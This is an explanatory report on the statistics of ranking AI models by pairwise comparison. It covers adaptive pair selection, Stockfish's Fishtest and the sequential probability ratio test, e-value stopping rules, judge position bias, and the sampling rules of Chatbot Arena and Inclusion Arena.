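Glickman and Jensen applied this idea to tournaments in 2005, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as their objective. They did so because standard designs for paired comparisons could not easily include what the organiser already knew about the players, and the pairing methods that did use this knowledge were often ad hoc.

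*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) groups this design with the Swiss system, as schemes that pair items of similar strength to get more information from each comparison. Many of the pairs this design would choose are similar in strength, but it would choose them for their expected information gain. In the example above, it would pair B with Y immediately even if their scores were far apart, which a Swiss organiser would never do.

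In education, paired comparison is called comparative judgement. Teachers choose the better of two pieces of work instead of marking each one. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment*, a study from the English exam board AQA, notes that existing adaptive algorithms often lack a formal theoretical foundation, which raises doubts about fairness. It proposes a design based on the Bradley–Terry model.

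The main practical difficulty is computing time. With 20 models there are 190 pairs and two possible results for each, so a direct calculation needs 380 new fits before every comparison. Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, developed a faster method called ASAP, mainly for judging the quality of images and video. It has three important features:

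- ASAP updates the strengths of all items after each hypothetical result. Most earlier methods saved time by updating only the two items in the pair, which led to worse choices as the data grew.
- It usually skips pairs with an obvious winner. This cuts the computation by up to 80% with no loss of accuracy.
- It chooses pairs in batches. Each batch is a spanning tree, the smallest set of pairs that connects every item, and ASAP looks for the tree with the most informative pairs. For twelve models that means eleven pairs per batch.

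The batches let several judges work at once, and they also improve accuracy. Without them, the program compared some items far more often than others, and its results got worse as the number of comparisons grew.

Mikhailiuk and colleagues simulated 200 items and counted the comparisons each method needed to reduce the typical error in the scores to 0.15 on their scale, or roughly 30 Elo points. ASAP needed 7,065, about a third of the number of possible pairs, while the best rival, also based on information gain, needed 10,550. At five seconds per judgement, that is 9.8 hours for ASAP and 14.6 for the rival.

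These savings are relative to other adaptive methods, so they don't show how much ASAP would save over random pairing. The simulated items also covered a wide range, with the best almost certain to beat the worst. In a narrower test, the best of 20 items would beat the worst about 76% of the time (a gap of 200 Elo points), and ASAP compared all pairs about equally often. This agrees with the Fisher information table, since no pair within that range is much more informative than another.

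The comparison also included TrueSkill's match-quality rule, which was accurate when the items were far apart but among the worst methods when they were close together.

ASAP's advantage was clearest when the goal was accurate scores. When only the order mattered, methods based on information gain were not clearly better than simpler ones such as the Swiss system, though ASAP still did best in the narrow and medium ranges.

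### The best rule changes with the noise

Jayasinghe and colleagues tested six ways of choosing pairs for comparative judgement in schools. Two were baselines, random pairing and pairing without repeats. Another, the entropy rule, picks the pair whose order is most uncertain, ideally one where each item has a 50% chance of being better.

The other three use the knowledge gradient. For each candidate pair, the program imagines both results, calculates how much each would improve some measure of the whole ranking, and averages the two. The versions differ only in the measure:

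| Rule | What it tries to maximise |
|---|---|
| KG-Tau | Expected change in the current order |
| KG-Entropy | Expected fall in uncertainty about each item's rank |
| KG-SSR | Expected rise in the spread between scores relative to their uncertainty |

They motivate the knowledge gradient with an example of five items. A and B are clearly the best two, but it is unclear which of them is better. E has lost every comparison so far but has never been compared with C. The entropy rule might pick C and E because that pair has no record, although C is almost certain to win. Comparing A with B would improve the ranking more. However, this mistake is mainly a risk for rules that keep a separate estimate for each pair. In a Bradley–Terry model, E's other losses would already imply that C is stronger.

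The entropy rule looks better in the simulations than in the example. The simulations covered 5 to 25 items, 5 to 30 comparisons per item and five levels of noise, with 50 runs of each combination. The items' true marks had a standard deviation of 15, and the program added random noise to both marks before choosing the winner. The entropy rule ranked the items most accurately at every noise level up to a standard deviation of 5. At 10, the highest level, KG-SSR ranked them more accurately.

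Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that the entropy rule starts to select pairs based on noise. Two nearly equal items each keep about a 50% chance of winning however often they are compared, so the rule can keep selecting them. Expected information gain is less prone to this because the variance of the gap between them falls with each comparison, and another pair eventually becomes more useful to compare.

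The practical difference was small. With ten items, 100 comparisons and the highest noise, the typical ranking had 9% of pairs in the wrong order under the entropy rule and 7% under KG-SSR, a difference of about one pair out of 45. At the same noise level, the entropy rule was still better when the aim was to estimate how uncertain each item's rank was rather than to produce a single ranking.

The highest noise level is probably the most relevant to AI models. Even at that level, an item one standard deviation above another would win about 86% of the time, a gap of roughly 300 Elo points. The leading models on a public leaderboard are much closer together than that, so their results are noisier than anything in the simulations. The entropy rule's success at low noise is therefore weak evidence for using it to compare those models.

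Adaptive rules can leave many pairs uncompared. In simulations with 15 items and 450 comparisons, the entropy rule used only 49% of the possible pairs and KG-SSR used 66%. The researchers' proof that the estimates converge on the true ranking requires every pair to keep appearing. Choosing a random pair 20% of the time raised the shares to 72% and 81% and left the rankings about as accurate as before, or slightly less so. Including some random pairs is therefore worthwhile, and it also helps with the bias that adaptive rules can cause, which a later section covers.

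### Choosing pairs for a particular goal

In ASAP's tests, different methods did best at estimating accurate scores and at finding the correct order. More generally, the best pairs to compare depend on what the evaluator will use the results to decide. The table shows which gaps matter in a pool of twelve models.

| Goal | Gaps that matter most | Number of pairs that decide the result |
|---|---|---|
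| Scores for all models | All gaps, especially the most uncertain | 66 |
| Full order | Gaps between neighbours in the ranking | 11 |
| Top three, in any order | Gaps between the top three and the rest | 27 |
| Single best model | Gaps between the best model and each rival | 11 |

An evaluator who wants accurate scores for every model might minimise the scores' average squared error or the overall volume of uncertainty. In *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation*, Li and Zhao (2024) analysed rules that choose whichever comparison most improves such a criterion, looking only one step ahead.

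Li and Zhao proved that this rule works in the long run, even though two comparisons may be useful only in combination. If the criterion matches the error that the evaluator cares about, no other rule ends up with a smaller error. The first comparisons must connect all the models, which takes at least eleven pairs for a pool of twelve. After that, the rule selects neglected comparisons by itself, because ignoring them would leave a large uncertainty in the criterion. The guarantee applies to large samples, so it doesn't settle which rule is best for a small number of comparisons.

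Finding the top few models is a different problem, since the order within the top group doesn't matter, and neither does the order of the models outside it. Goldberger and Rudi use Arena as their motivating example. Someone choosing a language model might use the leaderboard to narrow the field to a few candidates and then test those carefully on their own work.

A boundary pair is a pair of models in which one belongs in the top k and the other doesn't. The top group can be wrong only if at least one boundary pair is in the wrong order. The search for the best schedule can be described as a game. A designer divides the comparisons among all pairs, and an adversary then picks the boundary pair that would be easiest to confuse under that schedule. The best schedule makes the adversary's pick as hard to confuse as possible.

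The designer doesn't know the true strengths, so the algorithm learns the schedule during the evaluation:

1. Fit the strengths to the results so far and take the provisional top k.
2. For each boundary pair, calculate how much worse the model would fit if the outsider were at least as strong as the insider.
3. Stop if every such swap fits badly enough.
4. Otherwise, shift comparisons towards those that best rule out the most plausible swaps, with a small and shrinking share spread over all pairs.

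Suppose the two best models are 20 points apart and the third is 150 points further behind. An evaluator who wants to find the single best model should mostly compare the top two with each other. If the goal is instead to find the best two, their order hardly matters, and the evaluator should compare them with the third. So a schedule that is nearly ideal for one goal can waste most of its comparisons when it is used for the other.

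Goldberger and Rudi proved that no method with the same guarantee needs fewer comparisons on average as the permitted error rate approaches zero. They also ran simulations with a permitted error rate of 1% and 100 runs per setting. When they drew the strengths at random from a fixed range, the algorithm needed fewer comparisons than competing methods. It stayed competitive when the win rates didn't fit the Bradley–Terry model but still followed a consistent order without cycles.

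The results were less favourable when strengths were evenly spaced. The algorithm took longer to stop as the pool grew, while SEEKS, a rival method, did not. Goldberger and Rudi attribute this to their stopping test, which requires too much evidence when strengths are widely spread. In some cases, even a version given the best schedule in advance did worse than existing methods. A team with a fixed budget of 3,000 judgements could still use the schedule without the stopping test, but would lose the guarantee on the error rate.

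### When two models are almost equal

The same formula implies that comparing an even pair gives the most information about the size of the gap, and that an even pair is the hardest to rank. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of the gap is about 35 Elo points for an even pair and 36 for a pair 100 points apart. That error is small enough to show that the second pair has a clear favourite, but far too large to detect a lead of 10 points.

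For small gaps, the number of comparisons needed to find the stronger model grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number needed. Identifying a 100-point lead with 95% reliability takes a few dozen judgements, while a 10-point lead takes about 3,300, more than the team's whole budget. The next section works out such sample sizes.

This is a problem for any rule that must produce a complete order. The convergence proof in Jayasinghe and colleagues assumes that no two strengths are equal, and Goldberger and Rudi assume a gap between the last model in the top group and the first outside it. When Goldberger and Rudi ran simulations with random strengths, they discarded pools in which that gap was below about 3.5 Elo points, because the computation would have taken too long. The gap between Arena's top two models is not much larger than that.

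It may therefore be right to leave the two models tied. One simulation by Jayasinghe and colleagues used 50 comparisons among five items. The best and worst items, with true marks of 86 and 45, got clear ranks. For two others, with true marks of 66 and 65, the statistical model spread its probabilities over several ranks. More comparisons could eventually have separated them, but a difference of one mark is unlikely to matter to a teacher.

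An evaluator can accept any top group that is close enough to the best one, so that a tie at the boundary doesn't prolong the evaluation. Another option is to set a region of practical equivalence, a range of gaps too small to matter, before collecting the data, and then calculate the probability that the gap lies inside it. Jayasinghe and colleagues credit earlier work on comparing machine-learning algorithms with bringing this idea to the Bradley–Terry model.

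Failing to find a winner doesn't show that two models are equivalent, since a small sample can miss a real difference. Even for two identical models, it takes about 190 comparisons to estimate the gap to within 50 points either way with 95% confidence, and about 4,600 to estimate it to within 10. The margin for calling two models equivalent should therefore depend on the decision. If one model costs half as much as the other, it may be acceptable for the cheaper model to be as much as 50 points behind, which is a win rate of 43%, and the evaluator can use the remaining judgements elsewhere.

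## Comparing two models head to head

Chess engines are the closest precedent for comparing two AI models. Like a language model, an engine can be tested thousands of times without tiring or learning from the tests. Engine developers also need great precision, because a useful change to a strong engine may add only a point or two of Elo. The open-source engine Stockfish has a public system, Fishtest, for measuring such changes.

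### How Fishtest works

Volunteers lend Fishtest their computers. According to Stockfish's documentation, each machine downloads the current engine and a version with the proposed change, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results. The server adds up the results and stops the test when they are statistically significant.

Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains that a change normally has to pass two tests, one with fast games and one with slower games. If each test has 5% error rates and the two are independent, a worthless change passes both about 0.25% of the time, while a real improvement of the intended size passes both about 90% of the time. An AI team could do the same with a cheap model judge first and human judges second, as long as the two don't share a bias.

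The games start from varied openings, and the engines play each opening twice, once with each colour. Fishtest scores the two games as a pair. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* lists five possible outcomes for a pair, from two losses to two wins, and reports that scoring by pairs saves a lot of computing time.

A result that a forum user quotes shows how much. In the test given by Pollock, in *Ptnml(0-2)*, the new version passed after 184,664 games with an estimated lead of 1.11 Elo points:

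| Points from the pair | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 111 | 17,977 | 55,561 | 18,578 | 105 |

The variance per game is 0.134 if we treat the games as independent, but 0.051 if we use the pairs. Using the pairs shrinks the usual 95% margin on the lead from ±1.16 points to ±0.71, so the interval no longer includes zero. Most of the reduction comes from openings that favour White, where each engine tends to win its game with White and the two results cancel within the pair.

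Fairer openings leave less of an opening advantage to cancel. Laskos, in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (2019), found that variance fell by only 9% to 12% with nearly balanced openings.

Each part of this design has a counterpart in a comparison of AI models:

| Chess engines | AI models |
|---|---|
| Opening | Prompt |
| Colour | Order in which the judge sees the answers |
| Draw | Tie |
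| Two games from one opening | Two judgements of the same answers, one in each order |
| Fast games, then slower ones | Cheap judge, then a more careful one |

Fishtest also runs a statistical check to flag volunteers' machines whose results differ too much from the rest. An evaluator can use the same kind of check to find careless judges.

### Openings and prompts

Strong engines hardly ever lose from a balanced position, so the fairest openings don't make the best test for them. When Stefan Pohl, who compiles sets of openings, ran 1,000 games between Stockfish 16 and another top engine, Torch 1, from a balanced set, 91.6% of the games were draws. For this reason the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends balanced openings for weaker engines and biased ones for stronger engines.

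An opening can also be too biased. *Unbalanced Human Openings released* explains that if White wins both games, each engine wins once, and the pair is no more useful for comparing their strength than two draws. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a user played two copies of Stockfish against each other and let one search twice as many positions per move. The user concluded that about a quarter of the sampled openings were so biased that even this advantage didn't decide the pair.

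Prompts can fail in similar ways. If both models answer an easy question correctly, or both fail a very hard one, the judge has little to choose between. Keeping only the prompts that separate the models can favour one of them, because swapping the order of two answers doesn't cancel a prompt's bias towards one model the way swapping colours cancels a chess opening's bias. The choice of prompts therefore affects what the evaluation measures. For example, GPT-4's lead over Llama-2-70b-chat depended heavily on the topic, and changing the order of the answers would not have altered that.

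An evaluator can still choose prompts for the evidence they provide, if the calculation corrects for the choice. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) first fix the mix of prompts that the result should represent. They then select some prompts more often than their share of that mix, and weight each result to compensate.

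In tests on recorded judgements, a language model predicted which prompts would produce a clear preference. Selecting those prompts led to a verdict with fewer judgements than random selection in 57% to 59% of trials, a modest gain. Two plausible rules did worse than random selection. One favoured prompts where the preference was most uncertain, and the other favoured prompts where the two answers shared the least wording. The first rule's poor result makes sense, because a judgement that is equally likely to go either way adds noise but no evidence about which model is better.

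### Colours and the order of answers

Many judges prefer an answer partly because of where it appears, which is known as position bias. *Ask the Right Comparison* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes model judges as noisy and systematically biased. The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, once in each order.

*PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models acting as counsellors and found that swapping the order of the sessions was not enough to remove the judge's bias toward the first position. Each model held a session of 40 to 50 turns with each of 100 simulated clients, and DeepSeek-R1 judged pairs of sessions. With swapping alone, the session in the first position won 56.8% of comparisons and the other won 37.5%. The researchers then cut the sessions into stages and alternated them, so that the judge read A's first stage, B's first, B's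 second, A's second and so on. The split became 47.4% to 46.0%.

Model scores may still be fair when a judge leans towards the first position, because swapping the order gives both models the same benefit. Chen and colleagues call the results from swapping alone unreliable, but their figures don't quite show that. For two equal models, a split of 56.8 to 37.5 amounts to a head start of about 72 Elo points. If A is 100 points stronger than B, its apparent lead is 172 points when A goes first and 28 when B does. Averaging the two win rates gives a lead of 96 points, close to the true 100.

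A stronger lean toward the first answer shrinks the measured lead further. With a head start of 400 points, the same average would show a lead of only 34 points, because the first answer would win most comparisons whatever its quality. Swapping the order also fails if the size of the lean depends on which model comes first. For example, a judge might forget more of a long answer than of a short one by the time it has read both. Position bias can also produce cycles, which a later section covers.

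Showing each model first on half of the prompts is enough to cancel a judge's average lean towards the first or second answer. Judging every prompt in both orders takes twice as many judgements per prompt, and the second usually adds less than the first because it concerns the same two answers. Judging both orders is more worthwhile when the lean varies a lot between prompts or when answers are expensive to produce, as long counselling sessions are. It also shows which verdicts depend on the order. In PsychePass, once the stages alternated, the verdict changed with the order only when the two models were similarly strong.

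An evaluator who judges both orders should score by pair, as Fishtest does. Treating the results as independent makes the error bars too wide in chess, where the two results in a pair tend to cancel, but too narrow with AI models, where the better answer often wins in both orders. Suppose A wins both judgements on 350 prompts, B wins both on 350, and they split the other 300. These 2,000 judgements carry only about as much information as 1,430 independent ones.

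Removing position bias doesn't make a judge accurate. Chen and colleagues asked two professional counsellors to assess 30 of the cases and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge agreed almost perfectly with the counsellors when a strong model met a weak one. An evaluator most needs a good judge when the models are close, but when two strong models met, the judge's kappa with each counsellor was about 0.57, compared with 0.85 between the counsellors.

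### Draws and ties

A draw in chess is a result under the rules, but a tie between two answers can mean several things. The answers may be equally good in different ways, the prompt may be so easy that any competent model would answer it well, or both answers may be bad. A tie is good evidence that the models are equally strong only in the first case.

Suppose A wins 300 comparisons, B wins 200 and 500 are ties. The treatment of the ties changes the result:

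| Treatment of ties | A's score | A's estimated lead | Lead divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 55% | 35 points | 4.5 |
| Left out | 60% | 70 points | 4.5 |
| Coin flip for each | 55% on average | 35 points | 3.2 |

Leaving out the ties doubles the estimated lead but hardly changes the evidence about which model is better, because that evidence comes from the 300 wins and 200 losses. Flipping a coin for each tie adds noise and is useful only when the software accepts just wins and losses.

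How ties are counted therefore matters more for ratings than for a test between two models. If half of the ties come from easy prompts, counting each tie as half a win makes the models look closer than they are on harder prompts. Leaving ties out measures only which model wins when the judge has a preference. The evaluator should choose a method before seeing the results and report the share of ties with the score. Giving judges separate options for "both good" and "both bad" takes almost no extra effort and shows which kind of tie is common.

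A judge that declares few ties isn't necessarily detecting real differences. In PsychePass, ties made up less than 5% of results on most of the qualities judged, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that their comparisons discriminate well. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that a judge may also pick a winner without good reason when the answers are almost equal in quality.

### The sequential probability ratio test

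Fishtest decides when to stop with a version of the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It works as follows:

1. Choose two hypotheses, such as a gap of 0 points and a gap of 20 points in A's favour.
2. Choose the acceptable error rates: α for finding a gap when there is none, and β for missing a gap of the stated size.
3. After each comparison, divide the probability of the result under the second hypothesis by its probability under the first, and take the logarithm.
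4. Add up the logarithms. Stop and accept the gap if the total reaches log((1 − β)/α). Stop and accept no gap if it falls to log(β/(1 − α)).

The code in Debian's *SPRT.cpp* uses the same two formulas. With both error rates at 5%, the bounds are the natural logarithms of 19 and 1/19, or +2.94 and −2.94.

If A leads by 20 points and there are no ties, A wins 52.9% of comparisons. Each win for A adds log(0.529/0.5), about 0.056, to the total, and each loss subtracts about 0.059. A would need 53 wins in a row to reach the upper bound, so an early lucky streak rarely decides the test.

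A fixed test with the same 5% errors, one-sided, needs about 3,270 comparisons. The SPRT needs about 1,600 on average if the gap is real. The average depends on the true gap:

| True gap | Average comparisons | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,600 | No gap, 95% of the time |
| 10 points | 2,600 | Either, equally often |
| 20 points | 1,600 | 20-point gap, 95% of the time |
| 100 points | 200 | 20-point gap, almost always |

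These are averages, and some runs are much longer. Even when the gap is exactly 20 points, about one run in twelve takes longer than the fixed test would have. When the gap is 10 points, more than a quarter of runs do. A team with a firm budget needs to decide in advance what to report if the money runs out before the test ends.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer comparisons on average than the SPRT when one of the two hypotheses is true, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues recount. The SPRT still needs about 26,000 comparisons on average to detect a 5-point gap, and a fixed-length test needs about 52,000. Both numbers are about 16 times what a 20-point gap requires.

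The number of comparisons needed depends on the distance between the two hypotheses, so deciding whether A leads or trails by 10 points takes about as many as deciding whether it leads by 0 or 20. Testing between a 10-point lead and a 10-point deficit is often the better choice when neither model is the obvious favourite. The equal distance is also why the previous section gave almost the same number, 3,300, for identifying a 10-point lead.

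If the two hypotheses are too close together, the test uses more comparisons than it needs when the true gap is large. Confirming a true gap of 100 points takes about 200 comparisons with the hypotheses at 0 and 20, but about 67 with them at 0 and 100. Linscott, in *sprt and margin of error*, made the same point to a developer who had used Stockfish's settings for a much larger difference. Those settings suit small improvements, and anyone expecting a gap of 60 or 70 points would probably choose different ones.

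The basic SPRT requires the exact chance of every result under both hypotheses, but the chances of Fishtest's five pair scores aren't known in advance. Fishtest estimates them from the results as they arrive, which makes its test a generalised SPRT. According to Stockfish, this version behaves like the original as the permitted error rates become very small.

Fishtest also states its hypotheses in normalised Elo, which measures a lead relative to the noise in the results. The expected length of a test then doesn't depend on the share of draws or the choice of openings. In Pollock's example, the hypotheses were 0.5 and 2.5 normalised points. The measured lead of 1.11 ordinary points was about 2.5 normalised points, because scoring by pairs removed so much noise. The same scale would help an AI team that doesn't yet know how often its judges will call a tie.

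### Why repeated looks break an ordinary test

An ordinary test has a 5% error rate only if the evaluator checks the result once, after a number of comparisons chosen in advance. Suppose a team compares two equal models and checks for a significant difference after every 300 of its 3,000 judgements, planning to stop as soon as it finds one. Each check is another chance to find a difference that is due to luck. With ten checks, a team using a two-sided 5% test declares a false winner in about 19% of runs.

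The error rate gets much worse with more models and more checks. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times. Two standard methods, both set to a 5% error rate, made at least one false statement in 30% and 51% of runs. With only one check, at a planned time, the same methods made errors in less than 4% of runs.

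Repeated looks are most likely to produce a false statement when two models are exactly equal. When Khosravi and Huo ran the check again with real results for twenty leading models on six benchmarks, repeated looks with suitable standard methods produced a false statement in at most 4% of runs. Most of those models differed by enough that luck seldom reversed their order.

Stopping when an error bar becomes narrow enough can also be a problem. *CELEUS* points out that a 95% interval may no longer be right 95% of the time if the evaluator keeps updating it to decide when to stop. For two closely matched models the harm is probably small, because the interval's width depends mainly on the number of comparisons and hardly on which model is winning. Stopping as soon as one model is clearly ahead is much riskier.

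### E-values and anytime-valid tests

The SPRT lets the evaluator check the results after every comparison because its bounds already account for repeated checks. E-values extend this to cases where the evaluator can't name a likely gap between the models in advance or may want to stop for some other reason. They give an anytime-valid test, whose error rate holds however often the evaluator checks the data before stopping.

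An e-value is like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on A at even odds before each comparison. If the stake is 20% of the current money, a win for A multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the models are equal, these factors average 1, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every comparison, declare A better if it reaches 20, and still have an error rate of at most 5%.

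Suppose A wins 60 of the first 100 comparisons. That result is already significant in an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, but the gambler has only about 7.5 units. If A keeps winning 60% of the time, the gambler reaches 20 units after about 150 comparisons. We need the extra 50 because the betting method lets us check the results at any time.

The SPRT is a bet of the same kind. In the 20-point example, the gambler stakes 5.75% of their money on each comparison, and the upper bound of 2.94 corresponds to 19 units. Waiting for 20 units would take about 1,800 comparisons on average, compared with 1,600 for the SPRT and 3,270 for the fixed test. But a gambler who backs A never concludes that the models are equal. If they are equal, the gambler's test will probably run until the comparison budget is used up, whereas the SPRT would usually have stopped and accepted that there is no gap.

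The size of the bet affects how quickly the test detects a difference, but not its error rate. A gambler who keeps betting 60% of their money on a model that wins 60% of the time will lose almost everything, because the losses outweigh the wins. Khosravi and Huo average five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%, so the test doesn't rely on a single stake. In a simulation with six models and 15 true differences, a fixed stake of 25% confirmed about 7 differences after 20,000 questions, while the average of five confirmed 14.

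When either model could be better, the evaluator needs one gambler for each model. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues stop when either gambler has 20 units, which keeps the chance of naming the worse model below 5%. If the models might be exactly equal, the threshold must be 40 units, since either gambler could win by luck. They adjust each bet based on earlier results, and they use these tests as part of a method for ranking many models, which the next section covers.

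### The method of Gu and colleagues

Twelve models form 66 pairs with two possible winners each, so an evaluator runs 132 tests at once. If each test had a 5% error rate, some false results would be likely. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SERPANT, a method that limits the chance of making any false claim at any time during the evaluation.

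Khosravi and Huo explain that the method divides the permitted error equally among the tests. For twelve models, each gambler needs 20 × 132 = 2,640 units instead of 20. The number of comparisons rises far less than 132-fold, because the gambler's money grows exponentially when one model is better. If a model wins 60% of the time, the gambler betting on it reaches 2,640 units after about 390 comparisons, 2.6 times as many as it takes to reach 20. Once the tests have shown that A beats B and B beats C, the method also concludes that A beats C, which is safe only if preferences don't form cycles.

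The guarantee assumes that each prompt is an independent random draw from the same source. That assumption may be reasonable for a site where many visitors type their own prompts, but it is wrong for a fixed list of questions that the evaluator works through in order. If the first half of the list favours A and the second half favours B, the gambler backing A may reach the threshold before the second half begins.

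In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted SERPANT to fixed benchmarks and found false results of this kind. The adapted method stayed within its error rate when the items were independent and similar, but could exceed it when different items favoured different models or when several scores came from the same conversation. SERPANT wasn't designed for fixed benchmarks, so the finding concerns where it can be used and doesn't show a mistake in the method.

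Shuffling the prompts before the evaluation removes the problem with their order. Gao and colleagues group related scores into blocks, such as all the turns of one conversation. Fishtest scores two games from one opening together for the same reason.

In a check that any evaluator can copy, they also split 20 runs of a single model at random into two groups of ten and compared the groups as if they were different models. Any winner is therefore false. The adapted SERPANT produced more false winners than their own method did.

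## Scheduling comparisons across many models

The tests in the previous section help an evaluator decide when to stop comparing two models. A team with twelve models must also decide which of the 66 pairs to judge next, because it can make only a limited number of judgements. Several AI evaluations have chosen pairs using rules borrowed from chess and online games, and some have measured how many judgements the rules save.

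### Chatbot Arena's rules from 2023 to 2024

Around Chatbot Arena's launch in 2023, Chiang and colleagues switched it from pairing models by ranking to sampling pairs uniformly. By January 2024, the site was sampling unevenly again, concentrating votes on models of similar strength because their order was the most uncertain.

In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues present an adaptive rule for estimating the win-rate matrix, the table of every model's chance of beating every other. For each pair, the rule calculates how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for that pair's win rate. It then draws pairs in proportion to the result:

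chance of drawing a pair ∝ √(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1)).

Here n is the number of votes on the pair so far and V is the estimated variance of its results. The benefit of another vote shrinks quickly as votes accumulate. If two pairs have the same V, a pair with 10 votes is about 30 times as likely to come up next as a pair with 100. A higher V also raises a pair's chance, but only in proportion to its square root, so the rule mainly favors pairs with few votes.

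To test the rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 213,576 real votes and used the fitted scores to simulate new ones. They counted the votes needed to reach a given precision:

| Quantity to estimate | Random pairing | Adaptive pairing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-rate matrix, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 votes | 4,400 votes | 35% |
| Scores, to a precision of 0.3 (about 52 Elo points) | 17,200 votes | 16,400 votes | 5% |

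The gain nearly disappears for scores because a score draws on votes from the whole pool. Each entry in the win-rate matrix depends only on the votes for its own pair, so a pair with few votes stays uncertain until it gets more. A Bradley–Terry score can make up for those missing votes with votes on other pairs. If a team compares twelve equally strong models evenly, the votes on any one pair carry only a sixth of the information about the difference between its two models' scores. The rest comes from votes that link the two through the other ten. In a pool of 50 models, about the size of Arena's at the time, a pair's own votes carry 4% of the information.

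If the team spreads its 3,000 judgements evenly but skips one pair, the win-rate matrix has an empty cell, but the standard error of the gap between those two models rises only from 21 to 23 Elo points. Filling in neglected pairs is therefore useful mainly for completing the matrix, since it makes the scores only slightly more precise.

The simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so this test shows indirect evidence at its most reliable. Real preferences may depart from the model, in which case direct votes on a pair matter more than the test suggests. The rule may still be worth using to check for cycles, which also requires the matrix.

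### How Arena samples models now

Arena's current policy does not include the 2024 formula. In the version Arena updated on 30 April 2026, each publicly available model typically has the same chance of appearing. Arena says it adjusts these chances for leaderboard integrity and user experience, for example by sampling new or leading models more often. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later version of the policy, keeps the rule and both reasons but omits the example.

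Under the policy, companies can also test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels, but every comparison must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of comparisons must be between public models only. Arena may retire a model, for instance when a newer one in the same series replaces it or when several companies offer cheaper and strictly better ones.

These choices suit a public website as well as a statistician, since visitors presumably come to try the newest and best models. Showing those models more often also improves accuracy, because new models have the fewest votes and the leaders have the closest scores. Some models therefore collect far more votes than others, and a later section covers the dispute over how Arena has set these sampling rates. Arena states that it reweights the votes to keep scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities, and the next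 section examines this correction.

### Placement matches and nearby opponents

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) borrows more directly from online games. It collects judgements inside two apps, one for chatting with characters and one for practical tasks. The apps occasionally show a user two or three answers in the middle of a conversation and ask them to choose the best. By July 2025, it had collected 501,003 comparisons of 49 models.

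They paired the first ten or so models at random for about two weeks. Once that ranking had settled, each newcomer went through placement matches, which work like looking up a word in a dictionary:

1. Compare the new model several times with the model in the middle of the ranking.
2. If the newcomer wins more than half, continue with the upper half of the ranking. If it loses more than half, continue with the lower half.
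3. Repeat with the middle model of the remaining part.
4. Stop when fewer than three models remain or when a result is close to 50%. Set a first rating from the result against the last opponent.

Placing a new model by binary search in a pool of 100 takes about six opponents. Wang and colleagues made only ten comparisons with each opponent in one of their tests. A newcomer that is 100 points stronger than its opponent loses most of ten comparisons about 11% of the time, and the search then continues in the wrong half. The first rating is also rough, with a standard error of about 110 points after ten comparisons with an equally strong opponent. Fitting the results against all six opponents together would give a better starting point without more comparisons.

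After placement, Inclusion Arena uses proximity sampling, which pairs only models whose ratings differ by less than a set threshold. Among the eligible pairs, it favours those with the fewest comparisons.

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models spread over 1,000 Elo points to find the best threshold. The ratings were most accurate with a threshold of about 150 points. With a narrower threshold, too few comparisons linked distant parts of the ranking, and with a wider one, too many went to pairs with an obvious winner. In a related calculation with 10,000 comparisons, proximity sampling cut the total variance of the ratings by 37% compared with random pairing. Random pairing would need about 16,000 comparisons to do as well.

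That saving is much larger than Arena's 5%, probably mostly because the pool is widely spread. Random pairing wastes far more judgements in such a pool, as the section on Fisher information showed.

The gain was smaller with real votes. Wang and colleagues replayed 1,093,875 votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties, and kept only the votes that proximity sampling would have chosen. With a threshold below about 250 points, this did no better than using the votes in the order Arena collected them, and was sometimes worse. With a wider threshold, proximity sampling reached a typical error of 3.07 points using 66% of the votes, about an eighth fewer than the 75% that Arena's own sampling needed to reach 3.00.

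Even this figure is hard to apply to a new evaluation, because the "true" scores in the replay came from the same votes. Any method's error would fall to zero once it had used them all. The replay therefore measures how quickly a method approaches Arena's final scores, which may differ from the models' real strengths.

### The case for even coverage

These results are a good reason to use the simplest schedule, in which every pair gets the same number of judgements. The evaluator needs no provisional ranking and doesn't have to correct the scores for uneven sampling. The evaluator can also use the results to answer questions that arise later, such as whether three particular models form a cycle. A schedule aimed at finding the best model leaves little evidence about the others.

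Random pairing doesn't cover all pairs evenly. If the team picks a random pair of models for each of its 3,000 judgements, some pairs will get around 30 judgements and others around 60. A fixed schedule gives every pair 45 or 46. The team can use a repeated round-robin, in which each round has six matches and includes every model once. The 3,000 judgements fill 500 rounds, enough for about 45 complete round-robins.

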